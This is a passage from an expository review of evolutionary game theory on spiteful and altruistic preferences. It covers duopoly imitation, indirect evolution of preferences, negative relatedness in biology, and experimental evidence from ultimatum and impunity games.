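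Customers gain when total output rises from 2/3 to 1, because the difference between what they would have paid and what they do pay rises from 0.22 to 0.50. Their gain of 0.28 is larger than the firms' combined loss of 0.22. Behaviour that is wasteful for the players can therefore be good for society as a whole when it also affects people outside the game.

Trying to do better than others can also waste effort. In a contest, each player spends effort to win a prize, and a player's chance of winning rises with his share of the total effort. Gu, Hehenkamp and Leininger (2018), in *Evolutionary Equilibrium in Contests with Stochastic Participation*, show that with n potential contestants, the stable effort is n/(n − 1) times the selfish one. If two lobbyists compete for a $100 favour with chances proportional to their spending, selfish lobbyists spend $25 each. The stable amount is $50 each,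 so together they spend the favour's full value. With ten contestants, the stable effort is only 11 per cent above the selfish one. Konrad and Morath (2013), in *Evolutionary determinants of war*, apply Schaffer's concept to small groups of neighbouring countries and find that evolution favours preferences that lead countries to reject a wider range of peaceful divisions and fight instead.

### How far the imitation result holds

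Vega Redondo's result requires firms to copy whoever earned the most, regardless of why they earned it. *Imitation and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues, 2007) shows that even a tiny difference in fixed costs undermines this result. A firm with slightly lower fixed costs can move a little away from the competitive output and still earn more than its rivals. The rivals then copy its output, although its advantage comes from its costs. If firms can adjust their output in small enough steps, repeated moves like this can take the market to any output, and no single outcome is stable in the long run.

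Apesteguia and colleagues then tested this on 45 students in London, who played in fixed groups of three for 60 rounds. A group's profits were highest when each player produced 20 units. The selfish equilibrium was 30 units each, and the competitive output was 40. In eight of the fifteen groups, one player received a bonus of 50 points every round, which had the same effect as lower fixed costs. The prediction from simulations of imitating firms was that profits in these groups would be more than 35 per cent higher.

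The bonus made no significant difference. Average output was 34.1 without it and 34.7 with it, and profits were about 40 per cent below the selfish equilibrium in both cases. The most common choice was 40. So the competitive pressure was real, but simple imitation of the best performer does not fully explain it. The students also had unusually strong reasons to imitate, because the experimenters showed them each other's choices and earnings but did not tell them how choices determined earnings.

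Information about rivals seems to matter even when people know more about the game. Apesteguia and colleagues cite two earlier experiments in which participants who knew just enough to work out their best reply settled at the selfish equilibrium. When participants could also see their rivals' choices and profits, they competed harder and earned less.

Ireland raises the separate problem that a firm can beat the average while going bankrupt. Suppose a mutant loses 1, its rival loses 10, and two firms in another market earn 2 each. The other three firms average −2, so the mutant beats the average and should spread. But the two profitable firms have little reason to copy a bankrupt one. If firms ignore mutants that make losses, spiteful competition can push profits down to zero but no further.

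### Comparing payoffs with an opponent in a large population

Population size matters in Schaffer's argument because success depends on doing better than the average of everyone else, and one individual can noticeably lower that average only if there are few others. If individuals compare themselves only with the opponent they have just met, harming that opponent can be advantageous in a population of any size. *Pairwise Competition and the Replicator Equation* (Morgan and Steiglitz, 2003) changes the replicator dynamics to use this comparison. Two individuals meet at random, and the one with the lower score may switch to the other's strategy, with a probability proportional to the gap between their scores.

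The score depends on a number α between 0 and 1. At α = 0, the score is each strategy's average payoff in the whole population, which gives the standard replicator dynamics. At α = 1, it is what each of the two individuals has just earned from the other. For any α in this range, strategies spread as if w were −α, even in an infinite population.

The Hawk–Dove game illustrates this. Two animals compete for a resource, worth 0.4 in the simulations. Two doves share it and get 0.2 each. A hawk takes everything from a dove. Two hawks fight, which leaves each with −0.1 on average. Under the standard dynamics, two thirds of the population become hawks, and both types then get about 0.07 on average.

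In simulations with 1,000 individuals, the number of hawks settled at 667 when α was 0, 815 when it was 0.1 and 1,000 when it was 0.2. In an all-hawk population, everyone earns −0.1. A single dove would do better, earning 0, but every hawk it meets gets 0.4 from the meeting. When only the result of the meeting counts, the dove always appears to have done worse and tends to switch. Schaffer found a similar effect of small numbers in the same game. According to Neill, Schaffer's stable strategy plays hawk more often in smaller populations.

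The argument depends on how much individual contests decide who reproduces or whom others copy. Morgan and Steiglitz expect α to be small among animals, since an animal's success usually depends on more than how it did against its last opponent. A small α would make a population somewhat more aggressive without eliminating the doves. Their model is most relevant where the winner of a contest directly replaces the loser, or where people know only how they did against their own opponent.

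Truly small populations often die out. Spite may help keep a population small enough for selection to favor spite, because harmed individuals leave fewer offspring, but it also brings the population closer to extinction. In the simulations in *Signals and Spite in Fluctuating Populations* (2019), spite could still evolve reliably, but populations were significantly more likely to go extinct when it was present. Researchers may therefore be more likely to find spite where a few individuals compete within a larger population than in species with small populations.

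### Is harming others at random really spite?

The condition c < h/(N − 1) looks like Hamilton's rule with a negative relatedness. If relatedness is measured against the average of the whole population, including the actor, it must average zero. The actor's relatedness to itself is 1, so its average relatedness to the others is −1/(N − 1). Hamilton and several later biologists concluded that selection in a small population could favour spite even if the actor harmed others indiscriminately.

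Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020), in *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*, argue that this harm is selfish. Like Lehmann and colleagues, they count surviving offspring in a population of constant size, where harming someone frees places for everyone else's offspring, including the actor's. The calculation with a relatedness of −1/(N − 1) counts the actor's own share of these places as if it were a benefit to relatives.

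Suppose that the payoffs in the example of four individuals are numbers of young, and that four of the young will survive. If nobody harms anyone, each individual has 10 of the 40 young and can expect one survivor. If one individual gives up one of its young to destroy five of another's, it has 9 of the remaining 34 and can expect 1.06 survivors, so it gains from the act despite having fewer young. In a population of ten, with ten survivors, it would have 9 of 94 young and could expect only 0.96 survivors. The actor again breaks even in a population of six, because it gains survivors exactly when c is less than h/(N − 1).

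Indiscriminate harm spreads only if it benefits the actor. Patel and colleagues conclude that spite requires kin discrimination, the ability to aim harm at less related individuals.

Patel and colleagues apply this to "super-territories", areas larger than an animal needs, which some biologists had interpreted as a spiteful way to keep others from breeding. Their model gives a stable territory size of 1/(aN), where N is the population size and a is the share of its young that an animal loses for each extra unit of territory. If a is 0.05, the stable size is two units in a population of ten and one unit in a population of twenty. The earlier model that treated these territories as spiteful gave the same formula. Patel and colleagues disagree only about why a large territory benefits its owner. In their account, the owner's offspring face less competition.

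In 2013 Krupp, another biologist, proposed a different way of counting, which classifies harmful acts by their immediate effects and leaves out any benefit the actor gets from reduced competition. Holding a super-territory is then spiteful, because the owner has fewer young as a result and others lose even more. Patel and colleagues reply that this groups together acts with different causes.

Calling a behaviour spite or selfishness does not change whether it spreads, but it affects what evidence a biologist looks for. Male fig wasps, for example, fight over the females inside a fig, and they fight much more intensely when there are fewer males. If this is spite, the males should be able to recognise relatives and spare them, whereas selfishness requires no such ability, because the small number of rivals is enough to explain the fighting.

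In games played for money or profit, whether an act is spiteful depends on how one measures success. The firm that raises its output to 1/2 lowers its own profit and lowers its rival's by more, so the act is spiteful in material payoff. If success means having other firms copy its output, the firm gains, and by Patel and colleagues' reasoning the same act would be selfish. Morgan and Steiglitz describe their hawks as spiteful in Hamilton's sense, but those hawks also gain copies of themselves when they beat doves.

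## How a known wish to help or beat others changes what they do

In the previous section, the firm that flooded its market lost profit and came out ahead only because its rival, which kept producing as before, lost more. But a rival that knows a firm is determined to beat it may react in a way that raises the spiteful firm's own profit. Spite can then spread even in a very large population, where one individual can't noticeably lower everyone else's average payoff.

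Economists study this through indirect evolution, in which individuals inherit or copy preferences instead of strategies. First, two individuals meet and each does what he likes best given what the other does, so their choices form a Nash equilibrium. Then their material payoffs determine which preferences spread. The pleasure a spiteful player takes in a rival's loss affects how he plays but is not part of his material payoff. Alger (2022), in *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, contrasts this method with standard evolutionary game theory, which implies that nature has given people an automatic strategy for each kind of interaction. Alger objects that this conflicts with the idea that people understand their situation and choose how to act.

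### A rival that holds back

In the duopoly, where a firm's profit is x(1 − x − y), a firm that also puts a weight w on its rival's profit does best to produce

x = (1 − (1 + w)y) / 2

A selfish firm cuts its output by half a unit for each unit its rival adds, while a firm with w = −1 always produces 1/2.

Suppose a firm with w = −1 meets a selfish firm and each knows the other's preferences. The selfish firm expects its rival to produce 1/2, so its best output is 1/4. The price is then 1/4, and the spiteful firm earns 1/8 while the selfish one earns 1/16. Two selfish firms would earn 1/9 each. The spiteful firm therefore earns more than it would if it cared only about its own profit.

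Mild spite also raises a firm's profit. Against a selfish rival, a firm with w = −0.1 produces 0.355 instead of 0.333. If the rival didn't react, this would lower the firm's profit by only 0.0005, because small departures from the most profitable output hardly affect profit. But the rival cuts its output to 0.323, which adds 0.0038. Alger reports a general result by Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel based on the same logic. When players know each other's preferences and can adjust their actions by small amounts, some other preference can usually invade a selfish population. The exceptions are games in which one player's action has no effect on the other's best choice.

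### How much spite is stable

The table shows a firm's profit for three possible weights.

| | Rival has w = −1 | Rival has w = −1/3 | Rival has w = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Firm has w = −1** | 0 | 0.083 | 0.125 |
| **Firm has w = −1/3** | 0.056 | 0.094 | 0.120 |
| **Firm has w = 0** | 0.063 | 0.090 | 0.111 |

Firms with w = −1 can invade a selfish population but can't take it over, because they earn nothing against each other, while a selfish firm earns 0.063 against one of them. In a very large population of only these two types, meeting at random, the spiteful share would settle at 2/11, or about 18 per cent, and both types would earn 0.102 on average.

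If firms can put any weight on a rival's profit, the stable weight is −1/3. In the middle column, where the rival has this weight, a firm earns most by having it too, and each firm then earns 0.094. A newcomer with w = −1 earns more than its rival, 0.083 to 0.056, but less than the other firms earn when they face each other. A selfish newcomer also earns less than they do, at 0.090.

When all firms have w = −1/3, each produces 3/8 and earns 3/32, or 0.094, which is less than the 0.111 they earned when all were selfish. Spite benefits the first firm that has it, but leaves all the firms worse off once it is common. A firm that gave it up alone would earn even less. The four-firm population in the previous section had the same weight and output because the number of competitors was small, but here the result holds for a population of any size.

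### When altruism pays instead

Spite succeeds in the duopoly because higher output by one firm leads the other to produce less. In other activities, more effort by one person encourages the other to do more. Suppose that someone who puts in effort x while a partner puts in y earns

(10 + ky)x − x²

If k is negative, the partner's effort makes one's own less valuable, as when two crews fish the same lake. Economists call such actions strategic substitutes. If k is positive, the partner's effort makes one's own more valuable, and the actions are strategic complements.

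When k is 1/2, as in a project where good work by one partner makes the other's work more productive, two selfish partners each put in 6.67 and earn 44.4. If one of them instead has w = 1/3, and the other knows it, the altruist puts in 7.27 and the selfish partner responds with 6.82. The altruist earns 44.6, which is less than the partner's 46.5 but more than the 44.4 that each of two selfish partners earns, so altruism can spread. Two altruists earn 46.9 each, so a selfish newcomer, who would earn 46.5 with an altruist, cannot invade.

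In this family of games, the stable weight is

w = k / (2 − k)

The stable weight is 1/3 for the joint project and −1/5 for a lake with k = −1/2. The duopoly has the same form, with k = −1 and 1 in place of 10, so its stable weight is −1/3. *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?* (Bester and Güth, 1994) showed that the result depends on whether actions are substitutes or complements. According to Alger, Bester and Güth considered only weights between 0 and 1, which ruled out spite. Bolle and Possajennikov later allowed negative weights. Possajennikov's *On Evolutionary Stability of Spiteful Preferences* found that spite is stable for a large range of games of this kind.

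The same reasoning applies to creatures that have no feelings about each other. In the duopoly, w determines how much a firm cuts its output for each unit its rival adds: half a unit if it is selfish, a third of a unit at w = −1/3, and nothing at w = −1. Biologists have modelled animals that repeatedly respond to one another until they settle how much effort each will make. Alger points out that these animals' response rules have the same form as the best replies of altruistic or spiteful players.

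Let r measure how much more likely individuals are to meet their own type. The stable weight on another's payoff is above r when their efforts are complements and below r when they are substitutes. Alger suggests that generosity within families may therefore vary between regions. Whale hunting in the Arctic rewarded teamwork, whereas in farming societies one relative's work may have reduced the need for another's. This conjecture about the distant past could be tested by measuring how much people will give up for their relatives.

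### Earning more than a partner without spreading

The altruist in the joint project earned less than the selfish partner, yet altruism spread. Spite can fail to spread even when the spiteful partner earns more than the selfish one. If one partner has w = −1/3 and the other is selfish, the spiteful partner earns 43.7 and the selfish one 42.5. Two selfish partners earn 44.4 each, so spite cannot invade a large selfish population whose members meet at random.

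Koçkesen, Ok and Sethi (1997), in *The Strategic Advantage of Negatively Interdependent Preferences*, set out conditions under which concern for relative payoff gives players a lead over selfish players. They measure relative payoff as a player's own payoff divided by the group's average, and assume that some players care about both this ratio and their own payoff, while the rest are selfish. All players have the same options and the same material payoffs from them.

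Their first theorem covers games with strategic complements in which players who take higher actions always earn more than those who take lower ones, or always earn less. In any equilibrium where all the selfish players take one action and all the players who care about relative payoff take another, the selfish players earn strictly less. If only one player cares about relative payoff, the result holds even without the link between actions and earnings.

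The proof is simple for two players. Suppose the selfish player chooses *a*, the other chooses *b*, and the selfish player earns more. In equilibrium, the selfish player must earn at least as much from *a* as from *b* when the other plays *b*. If actions are complements, *a* has a larger advantage over *b* when the other player also chooses *a*. The other player would therefore earn more by switching to *a*, and would also draw level. Someone who cares about both earnings and relative payoff would make that switch, so the selfish player cannot be ahead in equilibrium.

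For games with substitutes, such as the duopoly, a separate theorem also requires that the game have no equilibrium in which two selfish players choose different actions. The Hawk–Dove game violates this condition. Suppose two doves get 10 each, two hawks get 1 each, and a hawk gets 15 against a dove, which gets 5. If a selfish player is committed to playing hawk, a player with w = −0.2 plays dove and finishes behind, because he would rather get 5 and trail by 10 than tie at 1 by fighting. *The strategic advantage of negatively interdependent preferences in action-monotonic games* (Hehenkamp, 2006) shows that the advantage also exists in some games that have neither complements nor substitutes throughout, and applies the result to two-player contests.

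When the whole population plays in a single group, a player's opponents are everyone else, so a higher payoff than theirs translates directly into evolutionary success. Selfish players then cannot drive out a lone individual who cares about relative payoff, if the conditions of the theorems hold. Koçkesen, Ok and Sethi (1997), in *Interdependent Preference Formation*, apply this to shared resources and public goods and conclude that such individuals eventually make up the whole population. They usually find a mixture of types instead when pairs meet at random in games with two actions.

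The analysis also covers parents who deliberately shape their children's preferences. Even if these parents care only about how much their own child earns, in some games over shared resources and public goods they all end up raising children who care about relative payoff. The duopoly suggests a reason. Against a selfish rival, the first child raised with w = −1 would earn 0.125, whereas a selfish child would earn 0.111.

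### If players cannot see each other's preferences

The main objection to these results is that people often don't know what others want. A firm with w = −1 whose preferences are hidden still produces 1/2, but a selfish rival expects an ordinary competitor and produces 1/3. The spiteful firm then earns 0.083, less than the 0.111 that selfish firms earn against each other, so spite only lowers its profit.

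This holds for other preferences as well. Alger reports that in very large populations whose members meet at random, selfishness is stable against any preference that leads to different behaviour if nobody can observe preferences. Ok and Vega-Redondo (2001) showed that selfish players can also resist invasion in finite populations that are large enough, but may fail to in small ones.

Spite can be profitable even if rivals don't always recognise it. Suppose that rivals treat a spiteful firm as selfish when they fail to recognise it, and that the firm knows whether they have. A firm with w = −1 then does better than selfish firms only if rivals recognise it more than two thirds of the time. With w = −0.1, they need to recognise it only about 8 per cent of the time, because mild spite reduces the firm's profit very little when it goes unnoticed.

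How much a signal reveals about an opponent's preferences can matter more than how often players receive it. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) found that signals that fully reveal these preferences can make an otherwise stable strict equilibrium unstable, even if the signals are rare. In a strict equilibrium, each player would do worse by changing his action. Pardo (2017) showed in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"* that these equilibria remain stable if the signals are almost uninformative, however often players receive them.

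Signals of spite must also be hard to fake. If a selfish firm convinces its rival that it has w = −1, the rival produces 1/4. The selfish firm can then produce 3/8 and earn 0.141, more than the 0.125 a truly spiteful firm would earn. If many firms did this, rivals would stop believing the signal and would no longer reduce their output.

Past behaviour can be more convincing, and Alger thinks the assumption of known preferences suits relatives particularly well because they can observe each other for years. Firms can also use contracts. Koçkesen and colleagues show that in a duopoly, an owner who wants only profit does best to hire a manager whose pay depends partly on relative profit. This works because the rival knows the terms and expects aggressive competition. If the owner could secretly change the contract, the rival would have less reason to hold back.

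Being known as spiteful may also drive partners away. A selfish firm earns 0.111 against another selfish firm but only 0.063 against one with w = −1, so it would avoid the spiteful firm if it could. Standard models of indirect evolution rule this out by pairing individuals at random. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) argues that the indirect evolution approach is incomplete unless preferences also affect who meets whom.

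### Partly moral preferences

Hidden preferences need not lead to selfishness if individuals tend to meet their own type. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, find that evolution then favours people who maximise

(1 − κ) × own payoff + κ × own payoff if the other acted the same way

A person's degree of morality is κ. Someone with κ = 0 is selfish, and someone with κ = 1 does what would be best for him if everyone did the same. The stable degree of morality equals r, the chance that a rare mutant meets another mutant.

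To see why, suppose almost everyone behaves one way and a rare mutant behaves differently. The mutant meets its own type with probability r and ordinary members of the population otherwise. Its average payoff is (1 − r) times what it earns against them plus r times what it earns against its own type. People with κ = r already choose the action that maximises this sum, so a mutant that acts differently earns less.

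In the duopoly with r = 1/2, partly moral firms each produce 2/7 and earn 0.122, compared with 0.111 for selfish firms. Two altruistic firms with w = 1/2 would behave the same way. But the two kinds of preference lead to different behaviour in the Stag Hunt. In this game, each of two hunters can catch a hare alone, worth 1, or try for a stag, worth 3 to each if both try and nothing to a hunter who tries alone. If both are hunting hares, an altruist with w = 1/2 won't switch, because he would lose his hare without helping the other. A partly moral hunter with κ = 1/2 would switch, because he gives half the weight to what would happen if both hunted the stag, and half of 3 is more than 1. Alger shows that the moral preference is stable in this game but the altruistic one need not be.

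Because r is never negative in this model, spite cannot arise. A concern for beating others returns when neighbours compete for the same breeding places. Lehmann, Alger and Weibull (2015), in *Does evolution lead to maximizing behavior?*, model a population divided into many small groups, whose young either stay or migrate and then compete for breeding places. If a behaviour has only a small effect on fitness, individuals act as if they cared about three things: their own payoff, what would happen if everyone in the group did the same, and how far ahead of their neighbours they are. If the effect is large, no simple goal of this kind describes their behaviour in general.

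### Making everyone more altruistic

Whether altruism can spread is a separate question from whether everyone would gain by becoming more altruistic together. In the duopoly, both firms would gain, since each earns 0.094 when both have w = −1/3, 0.111 when both are selfish, and 0.120 when both have w = 1/3. Milchtaich shows that if the equilibrium is stable, a small increase in everyone's altruism normally raises their material payoffs or leaves them unchanged. At an unstable equilibrium, it can make everyone worse off.

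One of Milchtaich's examples concerns a public good in a very large group. Suppose each person has one unit to keep or contribute, and everyone receives 2y + y² when the average contribution is y. At the margin, a contribution adds 2 + 2y to the public good, so it is worth more when others give more. If people value an increase in the public good a third as much as an equal gain to themselves, contributing is worthwhile only when 2 + 2y is more than 3. They are indifferent when the average contribution is 1/2, so the group can stay there, and each person is then 0.75 better off than if nobody contributed. If people value the public good more, at 0.4 instead of 1/3, the average at which they are indifferent falls to 1/4, and the gain at that equilibrium falls to 0.31.

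More altruism can therefore raise contributions and payoffs, even though both are lower at the new equilibrium of 1/4 than at the old one of 1/2. Neither equilibrium is likely to last, because if contributions rise slightly above it, everybody wants to contribute everything, and if they fall slightly below it, nobody wants to contribute. A group that was at 1/2 when it became more altruistic would now be above the equilibrium, so its contributions would rise until everyone gave everything and gained 2.

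The result depends on what "stable" means. Under Milchtaich's definition, an equilibrium is stable if players have an incentive to return to it after small departures. Stability under the replicator dynamics does not rule out the paradox, so a population that evolves this way could settle at an equilibrium where greater altruism makes everyone worse off.

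## How spiteful and altruistic preferences change a bargain

In the duopoly, a firm known to be spiteful earned more because its rival held back. A responder in the ultimatum game can gain similarly, because a proposer who expects him to refuse a small offer will make a larger one. The size of the increase depends on the weight w that the responder puts on the proposer's payoff.

### The smallest acceptable offer

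Suppose the players divide a sum of 1, and the proposer offers y and keeps 1 − y. If the responder accepts, his utility is y + w(1 − y). If he refuses, both players get nothing and his utility is 0. He therefore accepts when

y ≥ −w / (1 − w)

The smallest offer a spiteful responder with w = −0.25 accepts is 0.2. The proposer then keeps 0.8, and the responder counts a quarter of that, 0.2, as a loss, which cancels his own gain. An altruistic responder accepts even an offer of nothing, because he would rather the proposer had the money than nobody.

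A spiteful proposer may also prefer no deal to a bad one. His utility from a deal is (1 − y) + wy, so he is willing to offer at most 1/(1 − w). The table shows what happens when both players have the same weight.

| w of both players | Smallest share the responder accepts | Largest share the proposer will give |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or above | 0 | 1 |
| −0.1 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| −0.25 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| −0.5 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
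| −1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −1.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

At w = −1 they can agree only on an even split, which they value no more than having no deal, since neither is ahead in either case. Below −1 they cannot agree at all.

If the proposer knows the responder's weight and a deal is possible, he offers the smallest share the responder will accept. His own weight, w, doesn't change this unless it is above 1, because he values a unit he keeps at 1 and a unit he gives away at only w. A mildly altruistic proposer therefore makes the same offer as a selfish one. The division depends on the responder's weight, so an altruistic responder gets nothing, while one with a weight of −0.25 gets a fifth of the money. The spiteful responder accepts this offer, so no money is lost.

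### When the proposer has to guess

The proposer usually doesn't know how spiteful or altruistic the responder is. Suppose a selfish proposer can either demand 0.9, leaving 0.1 for the responder, or offer an even split, which everybody accepts. If a share q of responders would refuse 0.1, the demand earns him 0.9 × (1 − q) on average, so the even split earns him more when q is above 4/9. Mild spite is enough to make a responder refuse, since anyone with w below −1/9 turns down 0.1.

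Near the point where proposers switch to an even split, a little more spite among responders can raise the players' combined earnings, although proposers earn slightly less. If 40 per cent of responders would refuse a low offer, proposers demand 0.9 and earn 0.54 on average, responders earn 0.06, and refusals destroy the other 0.40. If 50 per cent would refuse, proposers offer an even split, and both sides earn 0.5 with nothing lost.

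The proposer's own weight matters too. A spiteful proposer loses less from a refusal, because it also denies the responder money. With w = −0.25, he demands 0.9 until about 57 per cent of responders would refuse. An altruistic proposer with w = 0.5 switches to the even split once about 21 per cent would. Spite therefore makes responders harder to exploit and proposers more willing to risk refusal. When the same people play both roles, these effects work against each other.

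### Why one fixed weight does not fit

Levine found that this conflict ruled out the simplest version of his model. He sorted the final-round demands from the four-country experiments into three groups. The last column shows what demands of exactly $5, $6 and $7 would earn on average at these acceptance rates.

| Demand out of $10 | Share of proposers | Responders who accepted | Average earnings |
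|---|---|---|---|
| About $5 | 28% | 100% | $5.00 |
| About $6 | 52% | 82% | $4.93 |
| About $7 or more | 20% | 65% | $4.58 |

Levine assumed that altruistic players made the lowest demands, ordinary players the middle ones and spiteful players the highest. For 65 per cent of responders to accept $3, some ordinary players must accept it and others refuse, so they must be indifferent between the two. Their weight on the proposer's payoff must then be w = −3/7, because three sevenths of the proposer's $7 is $3. But a proposer with this weight would prefer to demand $7, with an average utility of 3.71, than the middle demand of $6, with 3.43. Ordinary players' refusals therefore imply more spite than their demands do.

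His solution was to let a player's weight depend on what he believes about the other:

w = (own type + λ × the other's type) / (1 + λ)

λ measures how strongly people respond to the other player's character. The data fit if λ is 0.45 and the three types are about −0.9, −0.22 and some positive number. When two ordinary players meet, each has a weight of w = −0.22, so the responder accepts $4. A demand of $7 shows that the proposer is spiteful, which lowers an ordinary responder's weight to −0.43 and makes him indifferent about accepting $3.

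Levine then applied these numbers to a different game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to grab most of a growing pot or pass. He used the last move to estimate the altruists' type, 0.29, and the earlier moves to test the model. Players lost about 1.5 cents per game compared with the best choices under his model, and 14.5 cents compared with the best choices for selfish players. This is good evidence for the model, but the model does not always predict a single outcome. In the ultimatum game, the same types allow one equilibrium in which everyone demands $7 and another in which everyone demands $8.

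### Envy, inequality and standing

Responders also refuse small offers in several other models. In one, from *The role of envy in ultimatum games* (Kirchsteiger, 1994), players dislike each other's gains but care more about their own. In the simplest version, each player puts a weight between −1 and 0 on the other's payoff, so a responder always accepts an even split. Kirchsteiger suggests that bargaining breaks down mainly because proposers can't see how envious responders are and underestimate their envy.

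Envy can also explain why people refuse an offer and then propose less for themselves. In two-round bargaining, a responder who refuses can make a counteroffer, but the sum has shrunk. In an experiment by Ochs and Roth that Kirchsteiger discusses, 81 per cent of counteroffers would have given the responder less than he had just refused. Suppose $10 shrinks to $4 and both players have w = −0.5. In the second round, the responder can keep $2.67, because the other player will accept $1.33. The responder's utility is then 2.67 − 0.67 = 2. If he had accepted $4 in the first round, the other player would have kept $6, and the responder's utility would have been only 4 − 3 = 1. He therefore prefers to refuse the $4, giving up $1.33 to leave the other player $4.67 worse off.

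Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), assume instead that some people dislike inequality in either direction. With two players,

utility = own payoff − α × amount behind − β × amount ahead

α measures how much a person minds being behind, and β measures how much they mind being ahead. People mind being behind at least as much as being ahead, so α is at least as large as β, and β is between 0 and 1. A responder refuses any share below α/(1 + 2α). This threshold is 0.2 if α is 1/3 and 0.3 if α is 3/4, and it is always below one half.

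For someone who is behind, Fehr and Schmidt's inequality aversion, with weight α on being behind, is equivalent to a spiteful weight w = −α/(1 + α) on the other person's payoff. A responder with α = 1/3 and one with w = −0.25 therefore refuse exactly the same unequal offers. They differ only when they are ahead, when the first would give up some of their payoff to narrow the gap and the second would do so to widen it. Fehr and Schmidt believe that some people enjoy being ahead, but leave them out of the model because they have almost no effect on equilibrium behaviour in the games studied.

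A third approach, *ERC* (Ockenfels and Bolton, 2000), combines a concern for money with a concern for one's standing relative to the group. With two players, it also predicts that people will refuse small shares. With three, its predictions can differ from those of Fehr and Schmidt's model. If one player gets $4, another $8 and the third nothing, the first already has an equal share of the $12, so his standing would not improve if all three received $4. In Fehr and Schmidt's model he would prefer the equal division, because he compares himself with each of the others separately.

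With two players, the models make different predictions about large sums and about giving to someone who cannot refuse.

| Model | Is the same percentage more acceptable when the sum is larger? | What does a person give to someone who cannot refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed w between −1 and 1 | No | Nothing |
| Kirchsteiger, with envy that weakens as income rises | Yes | Nothing |
| Levine | No | Nothing |
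| Fehr and Schmidt | No | Half if β is above 0.5, nothing if it is below |
| Ockenfels and Bolton | Yes, unless concern for standing grows with the sum | Anything up to half |

Fehr and Schmidt's cut-off is 0.5 because giving away a dollar closes the gap by two dollars. They acknowledge that some people give amounts between nothing and half, which their formula can explain only if a curve replaces its straight line. Such gifts are a bigger problem for Levine's model, because no weight below 1 on the stranger's payoff makes it worthwhile to give away a dollar that is worth no more to the stranger than to the giver.

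### What people offer and refuse

*Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and Kuilen, 2004) combined 75 results from 37 papers. On average, proposers offered 40 per cent of the sum and responders refused 16 per cent of offers. Refusals were low partly because few proposers risked a small offer. In the experiments that Fehr and Schmidt list, 71 per cent of offers were between 40 and 50 per cent of the sum, and fewer than 4 per cent were below a fifth.

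*Social preferences across different populations*, a review of ultimatum and dictator games, reports that most responders refuse offers of a fifth or less of the total. If relative payoff were their only reason, more than half of responders would need to place a weight of −0.25 or lower on the proposer's payoff. A selfish proposer facing such people would earn more on average by offering half than by demanding 0.9, so fear of refusal could explain many of the even splits.

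Oosterbeek and colleagues found that both offers and refusals fall as the sum grows. This supports models in which money matters more, relative to standing or envy, when there is more of it, over models with a fixed weight. The change can be small, though. In an Indonesian experiment that Fehr and Schmidt cite, when the sum was raised fivefold, to about three months' income, the share of offers between 40 and 50 per cent fell from 66 to 57 per cent. The two conditions had only 35 and 37 observations, so some of that difference could be chance.

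Behaviour also varies between societies. In the four-country experiments, American and Slovenian responders refused significantly more often than Japanese and Israeli ones. Average offers are lower in some small-scale societies than in industrialised countries. 1cademy's *Rejection of Hyper-Fair Offers Due to Inequality Aversion and Social Debt*, an online teaching note, describes responders in Papua New Guinea who refused offers well above half. It attributes this to a dislike of inequality and fear of owing a debt they could not repay.

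Spite cannot explain those refusals, because a spiteful responder would be glad to come out ahead. Dislike of inequality is not a convincing explanation either. A responder would refuse 80 per cent of the sum only if his β were above 4/3, which means he would throw away a dollar of his own just to reduce his lead by a dollar. Fehr and Schmidt exclude such values as implausible. The fear of debt makes more sense, and it depends on what accepting a gift means in that society, which none of these models includes.

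### Refusals that cannot hurt the proposer

The impunity game is an ultimatum game in which the proposer keeps his share even if the responder refuses and gets nothing. A responder offered $3 of $10 trails by $4 if he accepts and by $7 if he refuses, so spite and dislike of inequality both give him a reason to accept. In the private version, the proposer never learns of a refusal, so the responder cannot use it to send a message.

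*Moral preferences in ultimatum and impunity games* (Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara, 2025) compared the two games online in the United States. Each participant played one of the games in both roles, with different partners, for 10 cents. As responders, they stated the smallest offer they would accept before seeing an offer.

| | Ultimatum game | Private impunity game |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 819 | 723 |
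| Average offer | 4.8 cents | 3.8 cents |
| Proposers who offered half | 84% | 61% |
| Average minimum acceptable offer | 4.0 cents | 3.1 cents |
| Responders whose minimum was half | 49% | 32% |

The difference in offers partly supports Kirchsteiger's view that proposers fear refusal. But most proposers still offered half when a refusal could not hurt them, so they either cared about the responder or wanted to act fairly.

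A responder who insists on half in the ultimatum game refuses 4 cents out of 10. Someone who did this purely to lower the proposer's payoff would need to give that payoff a weight of about −0.67 or lower, which would make half of the participants extremely spiteful. No negative weight explains the 32 per cent who insisted on half in the impunity game. If the same share insisted on half in the ultimatum game for reasons unrelated to the proposer's payoff, only the remaining 17 percentage points depend on being able to reduce that payoff. Those 17 points fit either concern for relative payoff or a wish to punish.

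The other refusals fit a concern for self-image better. People may not want to see themselves as someone who accepts unfair treatment, whatever happens to the proposer. In a second experiment, appeals to morality affected responders more in the impunity game than in the ultimatum game, as expected if principle matters most when refusing serves no other purpose. The first experiment gave weaker support, because a questionnaire about moral values predicted the minimum offers responders would accept about equally well in both games.

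These figures probably overstate how often people would turn down real money in private, because it is easier to refuse on principle when doing so costs only 3 cents. Oosterbeek and colleagues also found that responders are less willing to accept when they must state their choices in advance.

By contrast, a 2023 laboratory experiment, *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers*, supports the view that responders care about the proposer's payoff, whether out of spite, a dislike of inequality or a wish to punish. Its researchers recorded responders' brain and facial muscle activity as they considered fair and unfair offers in both games. Responders refused least often in the impunity game, and the researchers concluded that people refuse because of what a refusal achieves.

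Competition between responders creates a similar situation. In an experiment by Güth, Marchand and Rulliere that Fehr and Schmidt discuss, one proposer made a single offer to several responders, and the deal went to one of those who accepted, chosen at random. A responder who refused could not deny the proposer his share if anyone else accepted. By the fifth and final round, 71 per cent of responders were willing to accept an offer of zero, and the average offer had fallen to 15 per cent of the sum. A concern for self-image should have kept their minimum acceptable offers higher. Perhaps a bad offer is easier to accept when refusing it only means that another responder gets it.

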